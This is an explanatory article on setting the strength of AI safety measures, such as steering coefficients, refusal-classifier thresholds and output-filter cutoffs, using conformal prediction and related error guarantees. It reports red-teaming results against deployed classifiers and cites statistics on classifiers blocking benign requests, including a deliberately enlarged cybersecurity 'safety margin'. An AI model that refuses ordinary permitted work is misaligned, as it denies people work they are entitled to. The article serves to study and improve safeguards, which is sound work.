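# Setting the Strength of AI Safety Interventions with Statistical Error Guarantees

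## What is being set, and which errors it trades

Setting the strength of an AI safety intervention means choosing the number that controls how strongly a safety measure acts on a model's behaviour. Developers add such measures to language models to stop them from helping with weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse, and many have an adjustable multiplier, threshold or cutoff. Making a measure act more readily lets less harmful material through but obstructs more harmless work. A statistical error guarantee is a proven bound on how often one of these errors will occur, valid under stated assumptions about the data used to choose the number. Many methods that provide such bounds descend from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book. These methods require a sample of cases on which the developer can observe the errors,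 but no theory of how the model works.

The adjustable number is the intervention strength, written λ. Its meaning depends on the measure.

### Three adjustable measures

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations, the long list of numbers that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) illustrates the method with code safety, using the example of a user who asks a model about running a harmful command. The developer passes a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, averages the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracts the malicious average from the safe one. The difference is a direction, v. In later conversations, the developer replaces the activations h at that layer with h + λv, where λ is the steering coefficient.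 (The paper writes α for the coefficient; here α always means a permitted error rate.) At λ = 0 the model is unchanged. If λ is too small, the cautious behaviour does not appear, and if it is too large, the model's output degrades generally. Some effects also reverse as λ grows.

A refusal threshold, λ, determines when the system refuses a request, without changing the model. A classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the system refuses when the score exceeds λ. Anthropic guards its Claude models this way against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the classifier scores the prompt first and then the reply as the model generates it, so a refusal can also cut off an answer partway through.

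An output filter restricts what the model may produce. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for every candidate next token, the chance that the finished response will be safe if the model continues from that token. The filter removes candidates whose chance falls below a cutoff λ and rescales the probabilities of the rest. With a cutoff of 0.3, the filter removes a token with a 20% chance of leading to a safe response and keeps one with a 90% chance, whose probability relative to the other remaining tokens doesn't change.

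Raising a refusal threshold makes the system refuse less often, but raising the filter's cutoff makes it intervene more.

### What each error rate counts

A false refusal, also called a false positive or unnecessary intervention, occurs when a measure acts on something harmless. A missed harm, or false negative, occurs when the measure fails to act on something harmful. Both definitions depend on someone's decision about what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. That scope includes virology, toxicology and molecular design, because attackers and medical researchers both need them. Under this definition, the classifier makes no error when it fires on a vaccine researcher's request in one of these fields.

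Even when the labels are settled, the same mistakes produce very different percentages depending on the denominator. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated an email screen built on BERT, a small language model, and estimated its performance for a mailbox in which 2% of messages are phishing or spam. For 10,000 emails, the rounded estimates are as follows.

| | Screen flags it | Screen passes it | Total |
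|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless email | 58 | 9,742 | 9,800 |
| Harmful email | 199 | 1 | 200 |

The screen wrongly flags 58 of 9,800 harmless emails, a false-refusal rate of 0.59%. Those 58 are 0.58% of all emails, and the two figures are close only because almost every email here is harmless. If half the test set were harmful, the same screen would wrongly flag about 0.3% of all emails, though its false-refusal rate among harmless emails would still be 0.59%. The difference is larger for missed harm, since the screen misses 0.5% of harmful emails but only 0.01% of all emails. A screen that passed everything would miss every harmful email and still err on just 2% of the total. Errors can also be measured as a share of flagged emails. Of the 257 emails the screen flags, 58 are harmless, so nearly a quarter of its flags are wrong even though it flags few of the harmless emails.

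A guarantee must therefore specify the population it covers, usually by averaging a loss over that population. The loss scores the error on a single case, generally between 0 and 1. For false refusals, it is 1 when the screen flags a harmless email and 0 when it does not; for an output filter, it might be the fraction of a safe response that the filter altered. The average loss over the population, here all harmless emails, is called the risk. The operator then sets an error budget α, the highest acceptable risk. Small differences in α matter at scale. For a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, nearly all of them legitimate, Bista and colleagues estimate that a 1% false-refusal rate causes about 500 needless reviews a day and a 1.5% rate about 750.

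### What a guarantee promises

The operator cannot observe the risk directly, because most cases in the population have not yet occurred. Instead, the operator estimates it from a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training or tuning and serve only to choose λ. Bista and colleagues used 2,000 legitimate emails and no harmful ones, because the budget covered only false refusals.

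A mathematical result about the measure can rarely replace such data. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if their filter knew the exact chance of a safe ending at every step, a cutoff of λ would disturb a share of safe responses no larger than λ/(1 − λ) times the average odds of an unsafe response. For prompts that the unfiltered model answers safely 90% of the time, those odds are 1 to 9, so a cutoff of 0.1 would disturb at most 1.2% of safe responses and a cutoff of 0.3 at most 4.8%. A real filter has only a learned estimate of those chances, so the proof may not apply to it. Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose the cutoff using held-out safe responses.

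Exchangeability connects the calibration set to future cases. It is the assumption that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case would not change their joint distribution, so nothing except the labels "old" and "new" reveals which came later. Independent draws from one stable population satisfy this assumption, but emails from different sources may not. When Bista and colleagues calibrated the BERT screen to a 1% budget on legitimate emails from one public collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another, the screen flagged 2.1% of them.

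Even when the data are exchangeable, a calibration set may happen to contain unusually easy cases, and the λ it yields will then be too lenient. Guarantees address this in two ways. An average guarantee bounds the risk by α, averaged over new cases and over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A high-probability guarantee adds a failure probability δ and ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen setting has a risk of at most α.

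Neither the average guarantee nor the high-probability guarantee implies the other. Suppose a very large number of companies each draw their own calibration set for the same screen, with α = 1% and δ = 5%. If 90% of them end up with a false-refusal rate of 0.5% and the rest with 5%, the average is 0.95%, so the average guarantee holds. The high-probability guarantee fails because 10% of the companies exceed α, and δ allows only 5%. If instead 95% of the companies have a rate of 0.9% and the rest have 20%, the high-probability guarantee holds, but the average is nearly 1.9%, so the average guarantee fails. An operator who calibrates once and uses the result for months will usually care more about the high-probability guarantee, though it doesn't limit how high the false-refusal rate can be in the 5% of calibrations allowed to exceed α.

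The false-refusal rate varies widely between calibration sets when the sets are small. Bista and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of their calibration emails and chose a threshold from each by ranking, again with a 1% budget. With 100 emails, the false-refusal rate averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points, and some draws exceeded the budget. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

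### Why the best-looking setting disappoints

The obvious alternative is to try several settings on validation data and keep the one with the lowest error, or the most permissive one whose error meets the target, but this tends to understate the chosen setting's true error. Each measured error is the true error plus noise, so selecting for low measurements favours lucky settings as well as good ones. Suppose twenty settings all have a true false-refusal rate of 2%, and a developer tests each on its own 200 harmless requests. There is about an 85% chance that at least one records a rate of 0.5% or less. The developer would pick that one and report at most a quarter of its true rate. Testing all twenty on the same requests weakens the effect, because their errors then rise and fall together, but doesn't remove it.

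The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the amount of data, so it is not always serious. Bista and colleagues tuned a single threshold for the BERT screen on validation emails, aiming for a rate of 1%, and got 0.8% on fresh test emails. The same procedure with scores from Claude Sonnet 4 gave 4.0%. They present this as a failure of validation tuning, and it is one, but luck in the choice of threshold can hardly explain it, because a screen with a true rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails and the target allowed only 17. Claude returned only eleven distinct scores, so any threshold had to include or exclude large blocks of tied emails together, which probably caused most of the excess.

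Anthropic's own work provides a milder case. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by a weighted average and chose each weight to minimise the rate of successful attacks on the test set. They then reported the rate on that same set, so the reported rates are somewhat too low. The bias is probably small, because the search covered one weight per pair, the data comprised about 7,000 exchanges, and equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

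### How developers choose strengths now

Researchers mostly set steering coefficients by hand. They try a range of values, measure how often the wanted behaviour appears and how much output quality drops, and keep a value that looks acceptable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observe that there are many methods for finding a steering direction, but that how far to move along it is much less well understood. Their theory predicts a useful middle range of coefficients that varies with the prompt, so a coefficient chosen for one application may not suit another.

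Thresholds for deployed classifiers follow more explicit rules. For several of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the classifier threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In a two-stage version, a first classifier that needs little computation passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second one. They set the second threshold by the same 0.1% rule, and the first to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards). A wrong flag at the first stage only adds computation, so that stage can tolerate more of them.

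For each system, they then published the share of production queries it refused and the number of serious vulnerabilities that hired attackers found.

| System | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
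| Production system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The production system's first stage is a classifier that runs on Claude's activations and uses very little compute. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, that stage escalated about 5.5% of queries. The full system finally flagged 0.050% of all queries, some of which were presumably harmful, so this figure is an upper bound on the share of traffic wrongly refused, not a false-refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an earlier system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or nineteen conversations in a sample of 5,000.

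The figures on missed harm are weaker. A count of vulnerabilities per attack query depends on the attackers' skill and persistence and does not estimate the fraction of harmful requests that get through. The counts are also very small. One vulnerability found in 198,000 queries is statistically compatible with a true rate more than five times as high, which would be higher than the previous generation's.

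OpenAI instead limited the opposite error, missed detections. It chose the threshold of its first-stage biology classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content in a sample resembling production traffic (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The classifier's recall, the share of such content it caught, was 96.0%, and its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 73.7%. A second model then judged whether the flagged content was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, its recall was 83.8% and its precision was 64.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that favouring recall would sometimes block safe uses. The card does not give the false-refusal rate among harmless requests, and that rate cannot be calculated from precision and recall without knowing how common harmful requests were in the test.

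Anthropic's publications from 2026 describe the choice mostly in words. The cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released that year, block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this an adjustable "safety margin" and made it larger than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and more frequent triggering than for another model, Claude Opus 5, but its account of the cybersecurity classifiers gives no rule for setting the threshold. In biology, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked and later cut the number of blocks by about 85%, but the error rate can't be calculated from that relative figure. The company also said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, in a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and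 new AI safety fables*. This is a rate per session, not per query. If each session had twenty queries, a 0.25% chance of a switch at each query would affect about 5% of sessions.

In their main text, Cunningham and colleagues give no finite-sample guarantee for the thresholds, and neither do OpenAI and Anthropic in their accounts of how these classifiers perform. Such a guarantee is a bound that holds for the number of calibration cases actually used. The 0.1% and 95% figures are targets that the developers met on particular samples. OpenAI does not give its sample size beside the results, so an outside reader cannot calculate a bound for the 95% target.

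## Setting a threshold from ranked calibration scores

A finite-sample guarantee is easiest to obtain for an intervention that scores each case and acts when the score is high. The developer freezes the scoring model, collects n confirmed harmless cases and scores them. The developer then sets the threshold λ near the top of these scores, so that few harmless cases score above it. How near the top depends on α, n and the kind of guarantee.

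### The conformal p-value

For a new case with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as s, then p = 5/100 = 0.05. A small p means the new case scores unusually high for a harmless one. p is not the probability that the case is harmless, which also depends on how common harmful cases are.

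The measure acts when p ≤ α. If harmless cases in deployment are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the probability that the measure acts on a new harmless case is at most α. The proof uses only ranks. Suppose that no two scores are equal, and sort the new score together with the n calibration scores from highest to lowest. If the new score ranks r-th, r − 1 calibration scores are higher, so p = r/(n + 1). Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The measure acts only if r ≤ α(n + 1), and at most α(n + 1) ranks satisfy this, so the probability of acting is at most α(n + 1)/(n + 1) = α. If scores tie, the formula counts every tied calibration score as ranking above the new one. This can only raise p, so the measure acts no more often and the bound still holds.

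The argument holds whatever the scorer's accuracy or the shape of the score distribution, as long as the scorer treats calibration cases and new cases alike. A model trained on the calibration cases would probably score them lower than unfamiliar harmless cases, so new cases would rank too high too often. For the same reason, a developer who updates the model has to score a fresh calibration set.

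Because the bound holds for every α, the same calibration set can be used to set several thresholds. Bista and colleagues use three to decide how to respond to suspicious email. Their system clears an email if p is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst if p is between 0.01 and 0.10, sends it to a specialist if p is between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocks it if p is below 0.005. Under exchangeability, at most 10% of legitimate emails get reviewed or blocked, at most 1% go to a specialist or get blocked, and at most 0.5% get blocked.

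### Why the obvious threshold overshoots

Acting when p ≤ α is the same as acting when the new score exceeds the m-th highest calibration score, where m is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 100 calibration scores and a 1% budget, m is 1, so the conformal rule sets λ at the highest score. A new harmless case is equally likely to take any of 101 places in the ranking and exceeds λ in only one of them, so the average false-refusal rate is 1/101. A more obvious rule, lowering λ until a share α of the calibration scores lies above it, would set λ at the second-highest score. The new case would then exceed λ in two of the 101 places, for an average rate of 2/101, almost double the budget. The added 1s in the p-value correct for this by counting the new case along with the old ones.

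With thousands of calibration cases the correction is tiny, but the true error rate still varies from one calibration set to another and can be above or below the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by simulating 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with about half the cases from the class they wanted to protect from false alarms. In each data set they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the protected cases exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the measured error over five subsets of the data, did no better.

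Collecting more data does not solve this. It brings the true rates closer to 5%, but about half of them still lie above it.

### The umbrella algorithm

An operator who wants a high-probability guarantee needs a stricter threshold, which Tong and colleagues calculate with their Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm. It is named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who founded the theory of statistical tests that cap one kind of error and then make the other as rare as possible. It is called an "umbrella" because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The algorithm sets aside half of the harmless cases, trains the classifier on the remaining data, scores the cases it set aside and uses one of those scores as the threshold λ.

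To see which score to use, let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The true false-refusal rate is above α whenever λ lies below q. If λ is the m-th highest of n calibration scores, it lies below q exactly when fewer than m calibration scores exceed q. Each calibration case exceeds q with probability α, independently of the others, so the number that do so has a binomial distribution. The probability of breaking the budget is therefore

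V(m) = Σ (n choose i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

The algorithm picks the largest m for which V(m) ≤ δ. This gives the lowest threshold on the list that meets the requirement, and so the one that misses the least harm. The formula is exact if the scores have no ties and an upper bound if they do. Tong and colleagues also offer a version that repeats the random split several times and takes a majority vote. Their proof covers a single split, and they rely on simulations for the vote.

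The binomial step requires calibration cases that are independent draws from one population, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains, exchangeable cases may depend on one another, so even a large calibration set may not show where the population's top 1% of scores begins.

### An example with 2,000 cases

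Bista and colleagues use a calibration set of size n = 2,000 and a main budget of α = 1%. For these values, α(n + 1) is 20.01, so the conformal rule sets λ to the 20th-highest score. If there are no ties, the true false-refusal rate for a threshold at the m-th highest score follows a Beta(m, n + 1 − m) distribution, with mean m/(n + 1). For m = 20, the mean is just under 1% and the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. About one calibration set in twenty would give a true rate above 1.4%.

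The formula for V(m) gives the chance of exceeding 1%. At the 20th-highest score, it is the probability that a binomial variable with 2,000 trials and success probability 0.01 is at most 19, which is 47%. An operator who wants 95% confidence needs a higher score. At the 14th-highest, the chance of exceeding 1% is still 6.5%, and the 13th-highest is the first to satisfy δ = 5%.

| Rule | Threshold λ | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
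|---|---|---|---|
| Let 1% of calibration scores exceed λ | 21st-highest score | 1.05% | 56% |
| Average guarantee | 20th-highest score | 1.00% | 47% |
| 95% confidence | 13th-highest score | 0.65% | 3.8% |

The 95% rule leaves about a third of the budget unused on average, and its higher threshold lets more harmful cases through. Both effects shrink as the calibration set grows. With 20,000 cases, the rule would put λ at about the 177th-highest score, for an average rate of 0.88%.

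### How many cases a threshold needs

Even the highest calibration score is not a safe threshold if there are too few cases. With m = 1, the formula reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, the probability that no calibration score exceeds q. This probability must be at most δ, so n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α). For the average guarantee, the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), must be at most α, so n must be at least 1/α − 1.

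| Error budget α | Minimum n, average guarantee | Minimum n, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer cases than these minimums, a method based on ranks can keep its guarantee only by never acting. At the minimum, it can act but leaves much of the budget unused. For example, with 299 cases and a 1% budget, the threshold is the highest score and the average false-refusal rate is 0.33%. The last row is relevant to AI developers because Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations.

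Thousands of harmless conversations are easy to find, but the class an operator most wants to protect may be rare. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes a lung cancer data set of 181 patients, 31 of whom have mesothelioma. To keep the rate of missed mesothelioma below 5% with 95% confidence, the umbrella algorithm needs 59 mesothelioma patients for calibration alone. Even if all 31 were used for calibration, the lowest rate it could guarantee would be about 9%. The paper's alternative has no minimum sample size, but it assumes that the measurements in both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee may fail.

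### Calibrating on harmful cases

The method that bounds the chance of a missed diagnosis in the mesothelioma example can also bound the chance of missing a harmful case. The operator calibrates on harmful cases and sets λ near the low end of their scores, so that few harmful cases score below it.

Some robots already use this rule. A latent safety filter gives each action that a robot plans a danger score, using a compressed internal representation of what the robot observes. If the score is λ or more, the filter refuses the action and switches to a backup behaviour. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, set λ using n unsafe actions that were not used in training. λ is the k-th lowest of their scores, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down (the paper writes δ for α). A new unsafe action is equally likely to take any of n +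 1 places in the ranking, so on average it scores below λ with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. If the backup behaviour always keeps the robot in a state from which it can recover, this guarantee also limits the chance that the robot leaves such states at the next step.

The guarantee holds even if safe and unsafe actions have the same distribution of scores, but the filter then refuses many safe actions. For example, a threshold that lets through 5% of unsafe actions would also let through only about 5% of safe ones. Mootz and colleagues group similar situations and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse these safe actions to refuse every recorded unsafe action. Of the three filter designs they compared at the same α on a visual navigation task, the one with the fewest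 safe actions in mixed cells also refused the fewest safe actions. That design used a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels.

An intervention can itself cause harm. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) steer robots controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second model monitors the robot and rewrites the instruction during the task, which often helps but sometimes makes the robot more likely to fail. A predictor therefore estimates the benefit of steering at the start of each task. The researchers calibrated it on cases in which steering had lowered the success rate, with α set to 10%, and permitted steering only if the predicted benefit was high compared with the predictions for those cases.

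| | Steered when steering would hurt, before calibration | After | Steered when steering would help, before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38.9% | 9.3% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Physical robot | 61.1% | 2.2% | 100% | 99.6% |

Before calibration, the system steered whenever the predictor predicted no loss. Raising the threshold removed most of the harmful steering and little of the helpful steering, though overall success in simulation rose only from 75.0% to 76.0%. The proof works only if scores do not tie, because the written rule permits steering when the predicted benefit equals the threshold. If every harmful case had the same score, the rule would permit steering in all of them. Requiring the score to be strictly above the threshold would fix this, and the change would rarely matter for a predictor with finely graded outputs.

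All these rules rank a new case only against calibration cases of one class. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this is valid, because the cases within any one class are exchangeable if the whole data set is. An operator can therefore calibrate twice, with a separate budget for each error. Harmless cases give a lower limit for λ, below which false refusals may exceed their budget. Harmful cases give an upper limit, above which missed harms may exceed theirs. If the lower limit is below the upper limit, any threshold between them satisfies both budgets. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the scorer does not separate the classes well enough for a single threshold to satisfy both, and cases that score between the limits then need another response, such as human review. Each class needs its own minimum number of calibration cases, roughly 1/α for the average guarantee.

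When harmful examples are too scarce for this, a developer can still control false refusals but cannot tell from the guarantee how much harm gets through. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used only safe data to build detectors that flag unusual patterns in a language model's activations. With thresholds set to flag 5% of safe inputs, one of their detectors caught 36% to 72% of unsafe inputs, depending on the language model. A simple classifier trained with unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%.

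### Coarse scores in an email screen

Bista and colleagues' main experiment shows how much a false-refusal guarantee can reduce detection. They assembled 39,935 emails from four public sources. They used about 26,200 for training, 3,742 for validation, 2,000 for calibration and 7,991 for testing, of which 3,911 were legitimate and 4,080 harmful. Most of the harmful emails in the collection were ordinary spam, and 29% were phishing.

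They compared three scorers: BERT, which they trained on the training emails, and two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked to read each email and return a probability of phishing. For each scorer, they set one threshold on the validation emails and another by the conformal rule, both with a 1% limit on false refusals.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False refusals, validation threshold | Recall | False refusals, conformal threshold | Recall |
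|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds stayed within budget on test emails from the same mix of sources, though the guarantee does not cover emails from a new source. BERT's result is below the 1% that the rule gives on average, but only by about one and a half standard deviations, given the sizes of the calibration and test sets. BERT's recall may overstate how well it detects harm. A simple text classifier could identify an email's collection 97.7% of the time, so BERT may have learned to recognise the collections as well as the harm.

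GPT-4o lost more than a third of its detections under the conformal rule because its ten distinct scores left so few thresholds to choose from. One available threshold flagged 1.5% of legitimate test emails and the next stricter one flagged 0.1%, so the rule had to use the stricter one to stay under 1%. Similarly, Claude's false refusals and recall were identical at error budgets of 1% and 5%, because no usable threshold lay between them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, in general, the conformal rule's average error falls short of α by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that a new score ties with a calibration score. This shortfall is very small for continuous scores, but with ten distinct scores nearly every new score ties with an old one, so the result no longer limits the shortfall.

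Rescaling the scores does not help. Bista and colleagues tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard methods for turning scores into more accurate probabilities. Both gave exactly the same decisions as the plain validation threshold when applied to Claude and GPT-4o. These methods change the values of the scores but don't separate emails that share a score. The conformal rule cannot separate them either, because it only selects from the thresholds that the scores allow. Someone who knew the test labels could have picked the same threshold by hand.

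A finer score helps. The researchers ran GPT-4o again with some randomness in its answers and compared a single run with the average of three. Averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. Under the conformal rule, recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false refusals stayed at about 0.5%. Some of the gain may come from reduced noise rather than the finer scale. The validation threshold also improved but still flagged 1.9% of legitimate emails. Averaging triples the number of model calls. The averaging procedure is part of the scorer, so the developer must settle on it before calibrating.

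The alternative is to break ties at random. If G calibration scores are higher than the new score and E are equal to it, the randomised p-value is (G + U(E + 1))/(n + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This ranks the new case randomly among those it ties with, so the screen can flag part of a tied group and use the whole budget on average. GPT-4o's recall rose to 80.0%, with false refusals at 1.1%. The difference from the 1% budget could be due to chance in the test sample. Claude's recall barely changed, at 88.1%, and BERT's did not change.

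With random tie-breaking, however, two identical emails can be treated differently. For GPT-4o, 17.2% of decisions on the test emails depended on the random number, and decisions differed on 7.0% of emails between two runs with different random numbers. Bista and colleagues therefore kept the deterministic rule, which gives security analysts the same decision every time, and concluded that they would reject the original ten-score version of GPT-4o for a 1% budget.

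## Bounding an average loss that moves in one direction

A threshold on ranked scores controls an error that either happens or doesn't. But many interventions can fail to different degrees. A filter may alter a tenth of a safe response, for example, and a harmful answer may be mildly or severely harmful. Conformal risk control extends the ranking rule to such losses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that it keeps the average loss within a chosen limit if the loss on every case moves in only one direction as the intervention gets stronger.

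### The rule and its proof

Suppose raising λ makes a measure more cautious, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on case i at strength λ. The proof requires the following conditions.

- The n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.
- Raising λ never increases the loss on any case. Where a loss jumps, it takes the lower value at the jump.
- No loss exceeds a known maximum B, which is usually 1.
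- At the most cautious setting, λmax, every loss is at most α. For missed harm, refusing every request is such a setting.

The operator chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

or λmax if no setting satisfies the inequality. The extra B stands for the loss on the new case, which the operator hasn't seen and assumes to be as bad as possible. The expected loss on the new case is then at most α. This is an average guarantee.

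The proof compares the chosen setting, λ̂, with one that the operator could choose only by seeing the new case in advance.

1. Let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. It exists because λmax satisfies this requirement.
2. The new case's true loss is at most B. Any setting that satisfies the operator's inequality therefore also keeps the average over all n + 1 cases within α, so λ′ is no larger than λ̂. If no setting satisfies the inequality, λ̂ is λmax, and λ′ is again no larger.
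3. Since losses never rise with λ, the new case's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.
4. λ′ depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average loss, which is at most α.
5. The expected loss at λ̂ is therefore at most α as well.

For example, with 500 calibration cases, a budget of 5% and a loss of 0 or 1, a measure that makes k errors on the calibration set must satisfy (k + 1)/501 ≤ 0.05, so k can be at most 24.05. The operator may accept 24 errors but not 25, even though 25 out of 500 is exactly 5%. If the scores have no ties, a setting that permits 24 errors has an average error rate of 25/501, or 4.99%, and one that permits 25 has a rate of 26/501, or 5.19%. For 0-or-1 losses, this is equivalent to the ranking rule in the previous section. For losses that can fall between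 0 and 1, the same limit of 24.05 applies to the total loss, so a filter could alter a tenth of each of 240 responses.

The rule doesn't push the average loss far below the limit α. If the cases are independent, the losses are never negative, and no single setting makes many losses jump at once, the average loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). In the example, it lies between 4.6% and 5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels it missed. They split their images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. That share averaged 9.87%, within the limit, but its standard deviation across splits was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

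Monotonicity is essential because, if losses can both rise and fall with λ, the average loss under this rule can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the budget.

When raising λ increases the loss, the operator instead chooses the largest λ that satisfies the inequality. This applies, for example, when the loss measures an output filter's unnecessary interventions, because a higher cutoff makes the filter intervene on more safe responses.

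### How often a perfect filter would disturb a safe response

Value-filtered decoding, an output filter from Einbinder and colleagues, removes any candidate token whose chance of leading to a safe response falls below a cutoff λ. An intervention is unnecessary when the filter removes a token even though the unfiltered model would have finished safely. If the filter used the exact chances, a limit on how often this happens would follow from probability theory alone.

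Let Vₜ be the chance that a response will end safely after its first t tokens, if the unfiltered model continues it. Let p be the chance before the first token. Define

Sₜ = [(1 − Vₜ)/Vₜ] ÷ [(1 − p)/p].

Sₜ is the current odds of an unsafe ending divided by the odds at the start, so S₀ = 1. By Bayes' rule, Sₜ also equals the probability of the first t tokens among responses that end unsafely, divided by their probability among responses that end safely.

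Given the tokens so far, let s(y) be the probability that the next token is y among responses that end safely, and u(y) the probability among those that end unsafely. Token y multiplies S by u(y)/s(y). In responses that end safely, y occurs with probability s(y), so the average multiplier is the sum of s(y) × u(y)/s(y) over all tokens, which is the sum of u(y), or 1. S therefore stays the same on average in these responses. A process with this property is called a martingale, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

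Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, gives a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching *a*. A gambler in a fair game who starts with 1 coin and stops on reaching *a* coins still has 1 coin on average, so the chance of reaching *a* coins can't be more than 1/*a*.

Vₜ falls below λ exactly when Sₜ rises above [(1 − λ)/λ] × [p/(1 − p)]. The chance that this ever happens during a response that ends safely is therefore at most

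λ/(1 − λ) × (1 − p)/p.

This is the bound from the first section, written for a single prompt. Averaging over the prompts that produced safe responses turns the factor (1 − p)/p into the overall ratio of unsafe to safe responses. In one of the data sets that Einbinder and colleagues used, about 86% of responses were safe, so an exact filter with a cutoff of 0.3 would disturb at most 7% of the safe responses.

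If the chances were exact and at least one token passed the cutoff λ at every step, every response would also have at least a λ chance of ending safely, and filtering could never make a safe ending less likely. This limit on harm is weak at low cutoffs, since a cutoff of 0.3 ensures only a 30% chance.

### Why the filter needs calibration

A real filter uses a classifier's estimate of Vₜ. The martingale argument fails for an estimate because the average multiplier equals 1 only when S is the exact ratio of probabilities. An estimate can be too low throughout a response, or it can fluctuate for no reason. Small fluctuations matter because a single dip below the cutoff triggers an intervention. If the estimate had an independent 1% chance of falling below the cutoff at each of 500 tokens, the filter would disturb more than 99% of safe responses. In the experiments by Einbinder and colleagues,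 the average gap between predicted and observed chances of safety was 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the data set and the part of the response.

Conformal risk control works with any estimate. The researchers generate responses to held-out prompts with the unfiltered model and keep the safe ones. For each safe response, they record the lowest estimate across its tokens. The loss is 1 if this minimum is below λ, because the filter would then disturb the response, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only change the loss from 0 to 1, which satisfies the monotonicity condition. One pass through each response gives its loss at every λ.

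The researchers then choose the highest cutoff that disturbs at most ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ − 1 of the n safe calibration responses, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 860 responses and α = 5%, the limit is 42. If future safe responses are exchangeable with these, the filter disturbs at most 5% of them on average. The bound holds even if the classifier is poor, but the cutoff is then lower and the filter removes less harm.

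### How much safety the filter adds

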